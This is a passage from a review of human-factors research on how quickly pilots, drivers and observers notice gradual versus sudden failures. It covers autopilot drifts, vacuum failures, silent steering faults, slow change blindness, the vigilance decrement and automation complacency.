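The drift was also faster than labeled. Pilots responded to roll drifts after 8.2 seconds on average, when the aircraft had banked 8.8 degrees. A steady drift of 0.25 degrees a second would have produced only about 2 degrees. But the autopilot kept turning the control wheel another degree each second, and each degree of wheel added about 0.3 degrees a second to the roll rate. At that acceleration, the aircraft should bank about 10 degrees in 8.2 seconds, which is close to the actual 8.8.

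With passive roll failures, pilots took 13 seconds on average to respond, and by then the aircraft had banked by only 3.2 degrees. That is about a quarter of a degree a second, compared with about 1.1 degrees a second in the drifts. The sudden fault had the slower symptom, so the result agrees with the simple claim if failures are classified by what the pilot sees. Predicting from that claim how soon a supervisor will notice a fault therefore requires first working out how the fault will appear to the supervisor.

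The failures differed in what pilots had to notice as well as in speed. In a drift, pilots could see the wheel or column move when it should have stayed still. In a passive failure, they had to notice that a correction had not come, which they found much harder. Several said they waited for the aircraft to leave its path.

The three measures of lateness also give different results for the passive failures. The aircraft was banked less when pilots responded than in the drifts, but without warnings it had moved 30 feet sideways instead of 15 and descended 146 feet instead of 68. The failures began between 450 and 100 feet above the ground, where that loss of height matters more than a few degrees of bank.

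### Vacuum failure in real aircraft

The longest delays come from a study in real aircraft. In many light aircraft, a vacuum pump drives the gyroscopes in the attitude and heading indicators. When the pump fails, the instruments slowly begin to give wrong and conflicting information, and the first signs can be subtle, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association article *When the vacuum system fails proficiency prevails* (2006).

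Roy and Beringer (2002), in *General Aviation Pilot Performance Following Unannounced In-Flight Loss of Vacuum System*, tested 41 pilots, 25 in a Piper Archer and 16 in a faster Beechcraft Bonanza. The pilots wore hoods that blocked the view outside, and thought the evaluator beside them was assessing their instrument procedures. During a climb, the evaluator secretly switched off the vacuum or pressure supply. Roy and Beringer timed how long each pilot took to first say that something was wrong.

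| Aircraft and instruments lost | Condition | Mean time to report (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Archer, attitude and heading | Standard instruments | 7.3 |
| | 30 minutes' practice beforehand | 4.9 |
| | Vacuum warning light | 7.9 |
| Bonanza, attitude only | Standard instruments | 4.6 |
| Bonanza, attitude and heading | Warning flag on the heading instrument | 2.6 |

These times start when the supply stopped, so they include the time the gyroscopes took to slow enough to give false readings. Some pilots had also adjusted the attitude indicator before they said anything. A time of minutes therefore does not mean that a pilot watched a plainly false instrument for that long. The study did not test a sudden failure in the Archer for comparison, and the apparent benefit of practice in that aircraft was not statistically significant.

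Only one of the eight Archer pilots with a warning light noticed it. The light was small and dim, and the hood narrowed the pilots' view. The vacuum gauge sat on the far right of the cockpit, so only one of the 25 Archer pilots noticed it at the start of the failure. The others looked at it later to confirm what they already suspected.

In the Bonanza, pilots who lost both instruments reported the trouble about two minutes sooner than those who lost one, a statistically significant difference that Roy and Beringer attributed to the warning flag. But 4 of the 12 pilots who lost both instruments lost control, and the evaluator had to take over. None of the 4 pilots who lost only the attitude indicator lost control. Those who lost both fared worse, despite noticing sooner, because they had fewer working instruments left.

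All the Archer pilots kept control, but about a third failed to complete the approach. The pilots all flew by hand, with the autopilot off throughout. Their results show how long people can take to doubt a slowly failing instrument, but not whether someone supervising an autopilot would be slower or faster.

The study also gives some idea of how far simulator results can be trusted. In an earlier simulator experiment that Roy and Beringer describe, 10 of 12 pilots who lost both instruments in a Malibu lost control, exceeded the aircraft's limits or would have hit the ground, compared with 4 of 12 in the real Bonanza. Roy and Beringer thought the true rate lay between the two, because volunteers may be better than average and having a safety pilot aboard changes how people fly.

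### Silent steering failures in cars

Driving experiments vary the speed of a failure more systematically. They usually use silent failures because a car cannot warn of a problem it has not detected, as Hussain, Large and Harvey explain in their comparison of hands-on and hands-off driving. Their study concerns Level 2 cars, which steer and control their own speed while the driver is responsible for supervising them.

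The most thorough test of severity is still *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020). Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds watched a simulated car follow a bend at about 18 miles an hour. In each trial, the experimenters added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, and the driver took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The experiment used 28 versions of the failure and repeated four of them. The last two columns here are calculated from the line the researchers fitted to all the results from trials without a second task.

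| Error in rate of turn | Time until the car would leave the road | Mean takeover time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.73° a second | 2.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 1.20° a second | 4.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 0.52° a second | 7.1 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 0.30° a second | 9.6 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

Drivers took about five times as long to notice the mildest failure as the most severe one, but still had more than three times as long to correct it. For each extra second available, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to notice the failure and had 0.36 seconds more to correct it. Their responses to milder failures also varied more, and most of that variation was between trials by the same driver.

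The drivers let the car move further sideways in the slowest failure than in the fastest, but they took over when its heading was less wrong. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the car was about 5 degrees off its proper heading at takeover in the fastest failure and less than 2 degrees off in the slowest. It had moved sideways by about 0.3 metres in the fastest failure and by 0.5 to 0.6 metres in the slowest. Whether the drivers let the slow failure go further therefore depends on whether they were watching the car's heading or its position in the lane.

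The researchers thought drivers might be adding up error over time, much as in Gai and Curry's model. A driver who simply added up the heading error would take over at the same sideways distance every time, while an ideal observer of a drifting heading would let the car move about 2.7 times as far sideways in the slowest failure as in the fastest. The actual ratio was about two. However, pulling the paddle takes up a larger share of a one-second response than of a six-second one, and correcting for that could raise the ratio above 2.7. The experiment therefore cannot show whether slow drift was harder for drivers to notice than it would be for an ideal observer.

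Drivers left the road in only nine trials, but the conditions were easy, since they met a failure in every trial and had no traffic to watch. In a second set of trials, an additional listening task cut the safety margin by about 0.1 seconds. The researchers estimated that 1.3% of failures that allow two seconds would take an undistracted driver off the road, compared with about 0.5% of failures that allow more than four. They also estimated that another second of delay, roughly what surprise adds in other studies, would take the car out of its lane in more than 75% of failures on two typical British bends.

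Other studies have tested failures that leave drivers little time to respond. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulated car crossed into the oncoming lane on a bend, following a path based on test drives with a Volkswagen and a Tesla. The 32 drivers began steering within about 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, but none managed to control the situation safely.

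At the other extreme, drivers may partly follow an error if it is mild enough. In *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior*, Romano, Maggi and colleagues gave 16 drivers a lane-keeping system with a constant camera misalignment. With an error of 0.66 metres, drivers' average position shifted by about 0.1 metres in the same direction, and by as much as 0.2 metres for some. They also made more steering corrections, so they were countering most of the error. Because the misalignment did not grow, the experiment shows how much steady error drivers leave uncorrected but does not measure how long they take to detect a drift.

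The newest simulator studies mostly address other questions. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car silently steered toward a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the researchers had told drivers that the system might cause collisions. The study examined how drivers keep control during such a failure and did not compare slow failures with fast ones. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested displays that show the driver what the car has recognised and where it plans to go. It cites earlier work in which drivers responded more slowly and left their lane more often when they were busy with something else.

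Ordinary steering can look like quick detection of a failure. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) counted the seconds in which lane-keeping systems in production cars failed to warn the driver. Drivers seemed to respond four to five times as much after these silent seconds as after others, but most of the apparent response was ordinary steering through a turn, and the driver was already in control in 78% of the silent seconds. That left 48 silent seconds in each hour of driving when the driver was not in control, and the car's position in its lane varied much more after these than after the comparison seconds.

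### Varying only the speed of onset

None of these experiments changed how quickly a failure developed while keeping its final size the same. Beringer and Harris varied the speed of the failure together with the axis, the instrument or the phase of flight. Vreuls and colleagues used one setting for drift, and Roy and Beringer had no sudden version of the pump failure. In the Leeds driving experiment, the researchers varied the size of the steering error, which made the car drift faster or slower, but the error always reached its full strength within half a second.

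Gai's landing experiment came closest to isolating the effect of onset speed. He used the same airspeed errors with a fast and a slow onset, but he also changed the background disturbances. A controlled test would move the same attitude indicator by 25 degrees in one second for some pilots and over a minute for others, in the same turbulence, and time each pilot's first control movement.

Even that test would have a problem that is hard to avoid in a simulator, where the person is supposed to step in. Pilots who disconnected at once from the soft roll did so at about 12 degrees, so a roll meant to end at 30 degrees would never have got there. The two failures would have the same planned size, but the pilots would see changes of quite different sizes. Experimenters can let a slow change run to its end only if the observer cannot stop it, as when someone watches a changing picture.

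## Perception experiments on slow change

Psychologists have compared sudden and slow changes of the same final size by altering part of a picture either at once or over several seconds. Most of these experiments count how many people notice the change but don't measure how long they take. They therefore bear more on the stronger claim, that slow change is itself harder to notice, than on the simple one.

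### Why sudden changes draw the eye

When an object suddenly appears, vanishes or changes colour, the light from that spot changes within a fraction of a second. This brief local signal, called a transient, tends to draw attention to the spot, so viewers can notice the change without remembering what was there before.

Experimenters can hide the transient that a change produces by blanking the whole picture for about a tenth of a second while an object changes. Every part of the picture flickers, so the changed part no longer stands out. Viewers then often miss large changes, a failure called change blindness. They also tend to miss changes that happen during an eye movement, when the image smears across the retina. Shapes that flash up elsewhere in the picture, like mud hitting a windscreen, can cause change blindness without covering the change, because viewers lose the cue to where to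 look.

A slow change can go unnoticed without anything to mask it. An object that takes 12 seconds to change colour differs so little from one moment to the next that it produces no strong transient.

### Slow changes in full view

The first published test came from Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*. They altered photographs of natural scenes and made 12-second films in which each original dissolved into its altered version. In one set an object faded in or out, and in another an object or region changed colour. Viewers knew that something would change, watched each film once and then clicked where they thought the change had occurred. Other viewers saw the original for about 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered version. A control group saw the original switch directly to the altered version,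 without a blank.

Two later studies used similar methods, and the table gives the share of changes that viewers noticed in all three.

| Study | Change | Slow | Sudden, during a blank | Sudden, in full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simons and colleagues | Object added or removed | 64% | 57% | 97% |
| Simons and colleagues | Colour | 31% | 41% | 92% |
| David and colleagues | Facial expression | 15% | About three times the slow rate | 84% |
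| Frey and colleagues | Yellow to orange, three pictures | 0% | Not tested | Nearly 80% |

Viewers missed many slow changes even after these had grown to a size that almost everyone noticed when the change was sudden, as the stronger claim predicts. But viewers also missed about half of the sudden changes that came during a blank. Much of the advantage of a sudden change therefore seems to come from its transient, and is lost if the viewer blinks or looks away.

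The detection rates found by Simons and colleagues include lucky guesses. People who saw only one version of each picture and guessed which object would change colour were right 20% of the time. If viewers who noticed nothing guessed equally well, only about 14% saw the slow colour changes, and 26% saw those made during a blank. Viewers probably detected objects that faded in or out more often because a half-faded object is transparent and looks odd.

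The changed area ranged from under 1% to about 12% of the picture, and its size had no detectable effect on how often viewers noticed a slow change. An observer who added up evidence from the whole picture should have noticed larger changes more often. Simons and colleagues thought attention was the limit, because people who attended to the right spot could see the change happening.

Faces attract attention, so slow changes to them might be easier to notice. David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006), in *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, photographed scenes with three actors and changed one actor's expression, or the colour of an object, over 12 seconds. Viewers noticed only 15% of the expression changes, and even fewer of the colour changes. Across both kinds of change, people shown a version where the change happened during a blank noticed about three times as many.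 They knew the change would come with the blank, which may have helped them. They could also compare two images that differed by the full amount, whereas any two nearby moments in a slow film look almost the same.

The Frey figures come from *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024). The researchers made cartoon films in which a large central area, such as a car or a floor, changed colour over 16 seconds. Smaller details also changed within a second, such as a rocket that tilted the other way. Among 923 people who each watched one film, 12% noticed the slow change, while viewers noticed 44% of the quick ones. For the comparison in the table, the researchers chose the three pictures in which viewers had been worst at noticing the slow change, so the 0% is an extreme result. However, most people noticed the same colour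 change when it took one second.

Repetition did not help viewers notice slow changes. Eighty-two people watched five films each, reported what they had seen after every one, and noticed only 3 of 410 slow changes. The quick changes were not the main distraction either, because 58 people who watched films without them noticed only 4 of 174 slow changes. However, the instructions said only that the picture might change, so viewers may have been looking for the wrong kind of change. David and colleagues told their viewers to expect a gradual change, and detection tended to improve over the session, though the trend was not statistically significant.

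### What happens to the memory of the original

The lack of a transient explains why attention does not go to the right place, but not why people looking straight at an object miss a change in its colour. In one version of the cartoon experiment, a mark drew viewers' eyes to the centre, on or near the changing area, at the start and end of each film. Only 1 of 50 people noticed a slow change in any of five films. To notice one, they would have had to compare the colour in front of them with a remembered one.

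Viewers' memory of a picture may change along with the picture. Hollingworth and Henderson (2004), in *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, turned the viewpoint of a scene one degree at a time. Viewers often came to accept a considerably different view as the original. Yet people who had missed the rotation reliably noticed when the scene returned to the first view in a single step. Their baseline had apparently moved to the latest view, so the original now looked like a change.

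Another possibility is that viewers remember the original, but not well enough. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, tested this by hiding the picture after a slow colour change. Some viewers saw a plain grey cover, and others saw a busy cartoon, which disrupts the most fleeting kind of visual memory. The picture then came back, and viewers judged whether the coloured area matched what they had seen just before the cover. In the experiment where viewers were also asked about changes, 96.6% of 417 people failed to report the slow one.

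After the grey cover, viewers accepted the final colour more often than the initial one, so they had a fairly precise memory of what they had just seen. After the cartoon, they accepted both colours about equally often but rejected a very different colour more often. Other viewers watched films in which the colour never changed. After the cartoon, they accepted a similar colour they had never seen about as often as the true one. Frey and colleagues concluded that the precise memory fades too quickly, and the lasting memory is too coarse, for a comparison to reveal the change.

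If that is right, people should notice a slow change between very different colours, because even the coarse memory is precise enough to distinguish them. In the earlier cartoon films of Frey and colleagues, however, about three-quarters of viewers missed a slow change from blue to yellow. Either those viewers never made the comparison, or their lasting memory had shifted with the picture, as in the rotation experiment.

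More recent work suggests that people may also misperceive the present colour. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, showed people a cartoon couch whose hue moved around the colour wheel by 1.5 degrees a second for up to 40 seconds. Each person saw it once. A caption then asked about the colour of "THIS couch" while it was still on the screen, and the viewer picked the colour from a wheel. The 198 viewers picked hues that lagged behind the true one by 18 degrees on average, and the lag was greater in longer films. After 40 seconds, people typically chose the colour the couch had been about 27 seconds earlier. Only 21.7% said they had noticed a change.

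Frey and Whitney attribute the lag to serial dependence, a tendency to blend what one sees with similar things seen just before. In a new group, the average error fell to about 6 degrees when the couch suddenly became a boat of the same hue. The bias therefore seems to be tied to a particular object rather than to colour in general.

Viewers chose from the wheel only after the couch had disappeared, so part of the bias may have arisen in memory. *Serial dependence is absent at the time of perception* disputes that such biases begin in perception. Frey and Whitney argue that the growing lag rules out a memory that trails the picture by a fixed amount. But a moving baseline's lag would also grow at first, and 40 seconds may be too short for the lag to settle.

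### Sudden changes on a busy screen

These viewers only had to watch. People who supervise machines usually have several tasks, and they can miss sudden changes too. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 people oversaw a simulated aircraft and ground vehicle during eight five-minute missions. They identified targets, guided the ground vehicle past obstacles and answered radio calls. Eight times in each mission, an icon on their map jumped by two grid squares. They knew this might happen and had to press the space bar if they noticed.

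Half of the jumps came when the ground vehicle had stopped and its status bar was flashing. People noticed 13.3% of these, compared with 35.2% of the jumps without a flash. Parasuraman and colleagues call the two conditions "transient" and "nontransient", where "transient" refers to the distracting flash. Every icon moved suddenly, so the experiment did not compare slow changes with fast ones. The flash was also the signal to turn to another task, and the extra work may have contributed to the misses as much as the flash itself did.

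Even without a flash, people missed about two-thirds of the jumps, although the control group in the photograph experiment caught almost all sudden changes. Workload seems to explain part of the difference. Without a flash, people noticed 42% of jumps when they had few targets to identify and 28% when they had many. In a second experiment, a computer took over identifying targets halfway through some missions. People then noticed about 50% of the jumps, compared with 23% when they did everything themselves.

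A transient therefore helps only if the person is looking at the display and is free to respond. Someone who looks back at a map after an icon has jumped sees only its new position, just as they would if it had moved slowly. Abrupt failures should therefore lose much of their advantage over gradual ones when supervisors are busy elsewhere, unless an alarm sounds or the new reading is obviously wrong. The experiment did not test this, because no icon moved slowly.

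### Motion too slow to feel

The sense of balance also responds better to sudden than to slow change. Each inner ear has three curved canals filled with fluid. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends a soft flap, whose nerve cells signal the rotation. If the turn continues at a steady speed, the fluid catches up and the feeling fades within roughly 20 seconds. The canals thus register changes in rotation, and a person cannot use them to tell the body's total tilt.

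In laboratory tests, people sitting in the dark typically begin to feel a roll lasting a few seconds when it reaches about 2 degrees a second. When the roll accelerates steadily for longer, the threshold is around half a degree per second squared. Forward or sideways acceleration becomes noticeable at about 0.06 metres per second squared, or 0.6% of gravity. Thresholds differ several-fold between people, and a busy pilot probably notices less than someone concentrating in a laboratory.

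An aircraft that rolls at 1 degree a second, like the one in Beringer and Harris's soft-roll failure, can therefore reach a bank of 30 degrees in half a minute without the pilot feeling it. The roll from their runaway servo was well above the threshold. Other organs in the inner ear sense the direction of gravity, but they help little in a balanced turn, because gravity and the turning force combine to press the pilot straight down into the seat, as in level flight. At 30 degrees of bank the pilot weighs about 15% more, which is easy to miss if it builds up slowly.

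If the pilot then rolls quickly back to level, the canals register that movement, and the pilot may feel banked the other way, an illusion pilots call "the leans". Viewers of the rotating scenes made a similar mistake when they missed the slow turn and noticed only the return. In cloud or at night, a pilot can detect a slow roll only from the instruments. The crew of China Airlines 006 did not notice a slow roll in time.

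### From pictures to instruments

For Gai's two students, who watched a jittering bar, slow ramps were no harder to detect than the ramps' size would explain. The picture experiments seem to contradict this, but the tasks differed in ways that probably matter. The students had only one place to look and knew what to expect. The jitter may also have partly hidden the transient that each step produced, removing the usual advantage of a sudden change.

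Slow change may therefore be hard to notice mainly when people rely on a transient to draw their attention, or on their memory of what was there before. A gauge with a marked normal range requires neither. A pilot who looks at an altimeter and knows the assigned altitude can see an error of 300 feet, however slowly it arose. Viewers watching a couch slowly change colour can compare it only with their memory of it, because a couch has no correct colour.

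The results with pictures should apply best where a display has no marked normal value, such as a camera image, the sound of an engine or the position of a control. The turned control wheel that the crew overlooked in Norman's fuel-leak example fits this pattern, but the pilots may not have been looking at it.

Other differences make it hard to predict performance at work from these percentages. The viewers searched for changes, or at least watched closely, for less than a minute. Operators may watch for hours with other things to do, which should make them worse at noticing changes. But they also look at the same instruments many times, and a real fault often keeps growing or shows up elsewhere, whereas the pictures stopped changing after 12 to 40 seconds. None of the experiments gives a detection time that can be compared with the simulator times, and none tested trained operators on slowly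 drifting instruments.

Strategy may also affect detection. Simons and colleagues suggest that people make little effort to memorise a picture that stays in view because they expect any visible change to catch their attention. One participant in a pilot study realised that this was not working and began to study each picture at the start, close her eyes until the film ended, and then look for differences. An operator who writes down a reading every hour can make the same kind of comparison without remembering the earlier value.

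## Experiments on long watches and passive monitoring

The people in the picture experiments watched for less than a minute at a time. During the Second World War, radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the "blips" from German submarines as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the US National Academies book *Workload Transition*.

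In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in steps about a second apart and reported the occasional double step. They typically did this for two hours, and they noticed fewer double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

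### Three explanations of the decrement

A person watching for faint signals has to tell them apart from noise. Signal detection theory separates how well the person can do this (sensitivity) from how much evidence the person demands before responding (the criterion). Detection can fall because sensitivity drops, because the criterion becomes stricter, or because of lapses, periods when the person is not attending to the display at all.

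In an invented example, signals produce on average 2.5 standard deviations more evidence than noise does, and the person responds to anything more than 2 standard deviations above the noise average. Any of three changes would cut detection to 50%.

| State of the observer | Signals noticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 69% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity falls from 2.5 to 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
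| Criterion rises from 2 to 2.5 | 50% | 0.6% |
| Attention lapses 28% of the time | 50% | 1.6% |

Only false alarms distinguish the three explanations, and many experiments produce too few false alarms to do so. Over 200 events without a signal, this person would give about five false alarms after a loss of sensitivity, three with lapses and one with a stricter criterion. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) give this shortage as one reason why common vigilance tasks cannot measure sensitivity and criterion reliably.

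Researchers have disagreed about the explanation since they first applied the theory in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory blamed a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate report that by 1977 the reviewer John Swets had concluded that the criterion almost always became stricter during a watch. Sensitivity fell less often, and by about 20% when it did.

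Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a remembered standard. In his experiment, listeners became less sensitive to slightly louder tones when the tones came at 30 a minute, but not at 15. Sensitivity did not fall for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which listeners could detect without remembering earlier sounds. If he was right, long watches should make it especially hard to notice a drift on a display that doesn't mark the normal value, because people have to remember that value.

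A later analysis weakens that argument. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in many kinds of task. The largest average decline was in seven conditions where events came slowly and people did not have to remember a standard.

Recent experiments have varied the size of the signal to separate three possible reasons that detection declines during a watch: lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion for answering "yes", and more lapses. Lower sensitivity makes "yes" answers increase less steeply with signal size, a stricter criterion makes them begin to increase at a larger size, and lapses keep them below 100% even for the largest signals. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) tested 99 young adults and found evidence for all three. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis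 of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021) repeated the experiment online and compared the first and last four minutes. It found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but very little evidence of lower sensitivity.

Newer work supports this conclusion. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, found changes in criterion, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached a similar conclusion with a different task. The effects can also be small. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* used a task that required thought rather than fine perception. It estimated that lapses increased over time, but that this and other changes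 partly cancelled out and barely altered people's responses.

None of this explains why people lapse or become more cautious. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for the vigilance decrement. They cite recent experiments in which people who were more interested and motivated let their minds wander less and kept up their performance better.

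### Whether long watches hurt detection of slow failures more

The double step in Mackworth's clock test lasted only a moment, so anyone whose attention lapsed then missed it. Most equipment failures, however, stay visible. If a person's attention lapses for twenty seconds, detection is delayed by at most twenty seconds.

Consistent with this reasoning, Klein and Feltmate report that Broadbent, reviewing the field in 1971, found no decline in detections over a watch when signals were "non-transient", meaning that they did not vanish quickly. Gradual failures are usually non-transient, but so are abrupt failures that leave an instrument stuck at a wrong value. Broadbent's conclusion also concerns only how many signals people detected, so they might still have taken longer to detect them as the watch went on.

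The ideal observer described earlier gives rough estimates of the delays. A 20% loss of sensitivity would raise the detection time from 10 readings to about 16 for a step of one standard deviation, and from 67 to about 78 for a ramp of 0.01 standard deviations per reading. If lapses made the observer miss 28% of readings at random, or if the threshold were 40% higher, detection would take about 14 readings for the step and 75 for the ramp. As before, detection time increases by a larger proportion for the step. The ramp would have grown to at most 0.78 standard deviations by the time it was detected, instead of 0.67.

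Long watches can make both abrupt and gradual failures harder to detect. A person whose attention lapses can miss the transient of an abrupt failure. A drift that starts early in a watch may become visible only after hours, when the person is least attentive.

Theory therefore gives no clear reason to expect that a long watch reduces detection of gradual failures more than it reduces detection of abrupt ones. To test this directly, experimenters would have to present the same fault at two speeds, both early and late in a watch. The clock test could not make this comparison because all its signals were brief.

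### Watching automation while doing other work

Supervisors usually have work besides monitoring. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults steer a target with a joystick and manage the fuel in two tanks while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer of one gauge began to fluctuate around the wrong value. The computer detected and corrected most of these malfunctions. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the problem and press a key.

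The computer caught either 14 or 9 of 16 malfunctions. Its reliability stayed at one of these levels for some people and alternated between them every ten minutes for others. In the first ten minutes, the two groups noticed the malfunctions it missed about equally often. People with variable automation did significantly better in all eleven remaining ten-minute blocks. They were soon catching more than 80% of the misses, while people with constant automation continued to do poorly.

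The researchers switched the computer's monitoring off entirely for the last twenty minutes. People who had been used to constant automation improved but did not catch up with the others.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes experiments with 40 people. After about twenty minutes, people were worse at catching failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. This difference disappeared when their only task was to watch the gauges, and they then caught failures very efficiently. Boredom alone therefore does not explain the poor results with constant reliability.

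These people had reason to keep checking, because they knew the computer was unreliable and it missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes. Real automation usually fails much less often. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail just once, early or late in a session. When people had several tasks to do, fewer noticed the late failure than the early one.

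Automation does not always have this effect. In a 1989 air traffic control simulation, people were no worse at detecting aircraft conflicts that a computer aid had missed than at detecting the same conflicts without an aid.

The gauge experiments provide little evidence about slow failures, because the pointer's average position changed suddenly and the person had only ten seconds to respond. If one glance is enough to see a fault, someone who looks at the gauges every 25 seconds will catch 40% of faults that last ten seconds. The same person would notice a fault within 25 seconds if it stayed visible for several minutes. Checking this rarely therefore means missing most brief faults, but it might hardly matter for a slow drift, provided the gauge shows what is normal.

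### Complacency and sensible neglect

Researchers often call this kind of neglect complacency. A coding manual for US aviation incident reports, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, defines it as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance" based on an unjustified belief that all is well. The gauge experiments show, more specifically, that people with several tasks stopped checking the automated one often enough to catch its failures.

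Checking the gauges infrequently can be a reasonable use of time. A person has to look away from the joystick task to check them, and if the automation is good, most checks reveal nothing. The researchers had also told people to focus on steering and fuel while still supervising the automation. A low detection rate does not prove that someone checked too seldom unless we know how often it would have been best to check.

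*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model for calculating the best way to divide attention among tasks by assigning a penalty to each option. In the model, the best strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. In earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the model recommended, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient.

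In the gauge experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in steering or fuel management between people with constant automation and the others. This is some evidence against the idea that people made a sensible choice to neglect the gauges so they could do better on the other two tasks. The time saved may have brought no benefit, or the groups may have been too small to reveal one.

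People also adjust poorly to differences in reliability. In the gauge experiment, people with the less reliable constant automation were no better at catching its misses than those with the more reliable version, even though the less reliable version missed more than three times as many malfunctions. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, gave 96 people three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. People looked at all three about equally often and were about equally good at catching their failures. They overlooked about 2.5 times as many misses by the automation as false alarms, since a miss produces no alert to draw their attention.

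If people divide their attention without much regard to reliability, they have to notice that a system has gotten worse before they will check it more often.

### Controlling by hand or watching an autopilot

Researchers have also disagreed about whether people notice failures better when they control a system themselves. Norman thought that a pilot flying by hand would feel the growing need for correction that an autopilot hides. In the 1970s, two groups tested the effect of manual control and got opposite results.

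In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens had male students at the University of Illinois either use a joystick to follow a moving target with a cursor or watch a simulated autopilot do it. Normally, the controls affected both the cursor's speed and its acceleration. About five times in each 150-second trial, they suddenly began to affect mainly its acceleration, so the controller had to anticipate much more. Students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they did not respond within six seconds, the system returned to normal.

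Students who steered noticed more of the changes, and noticed them sooner, than those who monitored. They may have benefited from the feel of the joystick, from testing the system by moving it, or from a better understanding of how the system behaved. The researchers examined the last possibility by having people switch roles after three days. After the switch, people who had started by steering monitored better than people who had just started monitoring, but those who had started by monitoring gained little when they began to steer.

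The effect of the joystick's feel is harder to assess. In another of their experiments, which Gawron describes, people detected changes just as well with a joystick that offered no resistance. In a further experiment, mental arithmetic made monitors worse at detecting changes, but a second steering task did not. For people who steered by hand, the second steering task made detection worse and the arithmetic did not. Mental work therefore seems to interfere with monitoring, and work with the hands seems to interfere with manual control.

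Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots make simulated landings with no outside view. The autopilot controlled both sideways and vertical movement, only one of these, or neither. The researchers also varied the wind, from calm air to a tailwind with gusts of 30 knots, and made either the sideways or the vertical guidance fail on some landings. According to Gawron, pilots took longer to notice failures in the direction they were controlling by hand, and the only failures they missed were in that direction.

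Gawron also writes that the pilots' workload rose sharply as the autopilot did more. This is probably a slip, because the usual explanation of the results would then have no basis. In 1981 William Rouse suggested that manual control helps when it provides cues to the failure and leaves enough attention free to use them, and otherwise only adds work. The students steered one cursor, whose behaviour directly revealed the change. The pilots had to fly an approach in gusts while reading several instruments. Sheridan had made a similar recommendation in 1976, that the machine take control when steering leaves a person little time for displays that might reveal a failure.

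Rouse's explanation fits both sets of results, but the experiments also differed in their participants, equipment and failures. A proper test of the explanation would have varied workload and cues separately within one task, which neither group of researchers did.

The failures the students faced were all sudden. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, van den Eijkel (2023) compared how pilots detected gradual failures in manual and automatic flight. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-engined light aircraft, believing they were judging the simulator's realism. In one failure, the left engine lost all power over a minute. In the other, ice gradually made the nose rise and the elevator less effective. Each pilot experienced each failure once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot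 on, which counteracted the failures and so masked part of their effect.

| Failure | Control | Mean detection time (seconds) | Range (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine losing power | Manual | 20.8 | 8–42 |
| Engine losing power | Autopilot | 20.4 | 9–39 |
| Ice building up | Manual | 69.8 | 37–92 |
| Ice building up | Autopilot | 77.7 | 52–95 |

The eight-second difference with ice was just short of statistical significance. There was practically no difference with the engine failure, but pilots noticed the failure in different ways. When they flew by hand, 13 of the 20 noticed the aircraft's movement. With the autopilot on, 13 noticed a falling engine pressure reading, and nobody mentioned the control wheel, although the autopilot was turning it to compensate.

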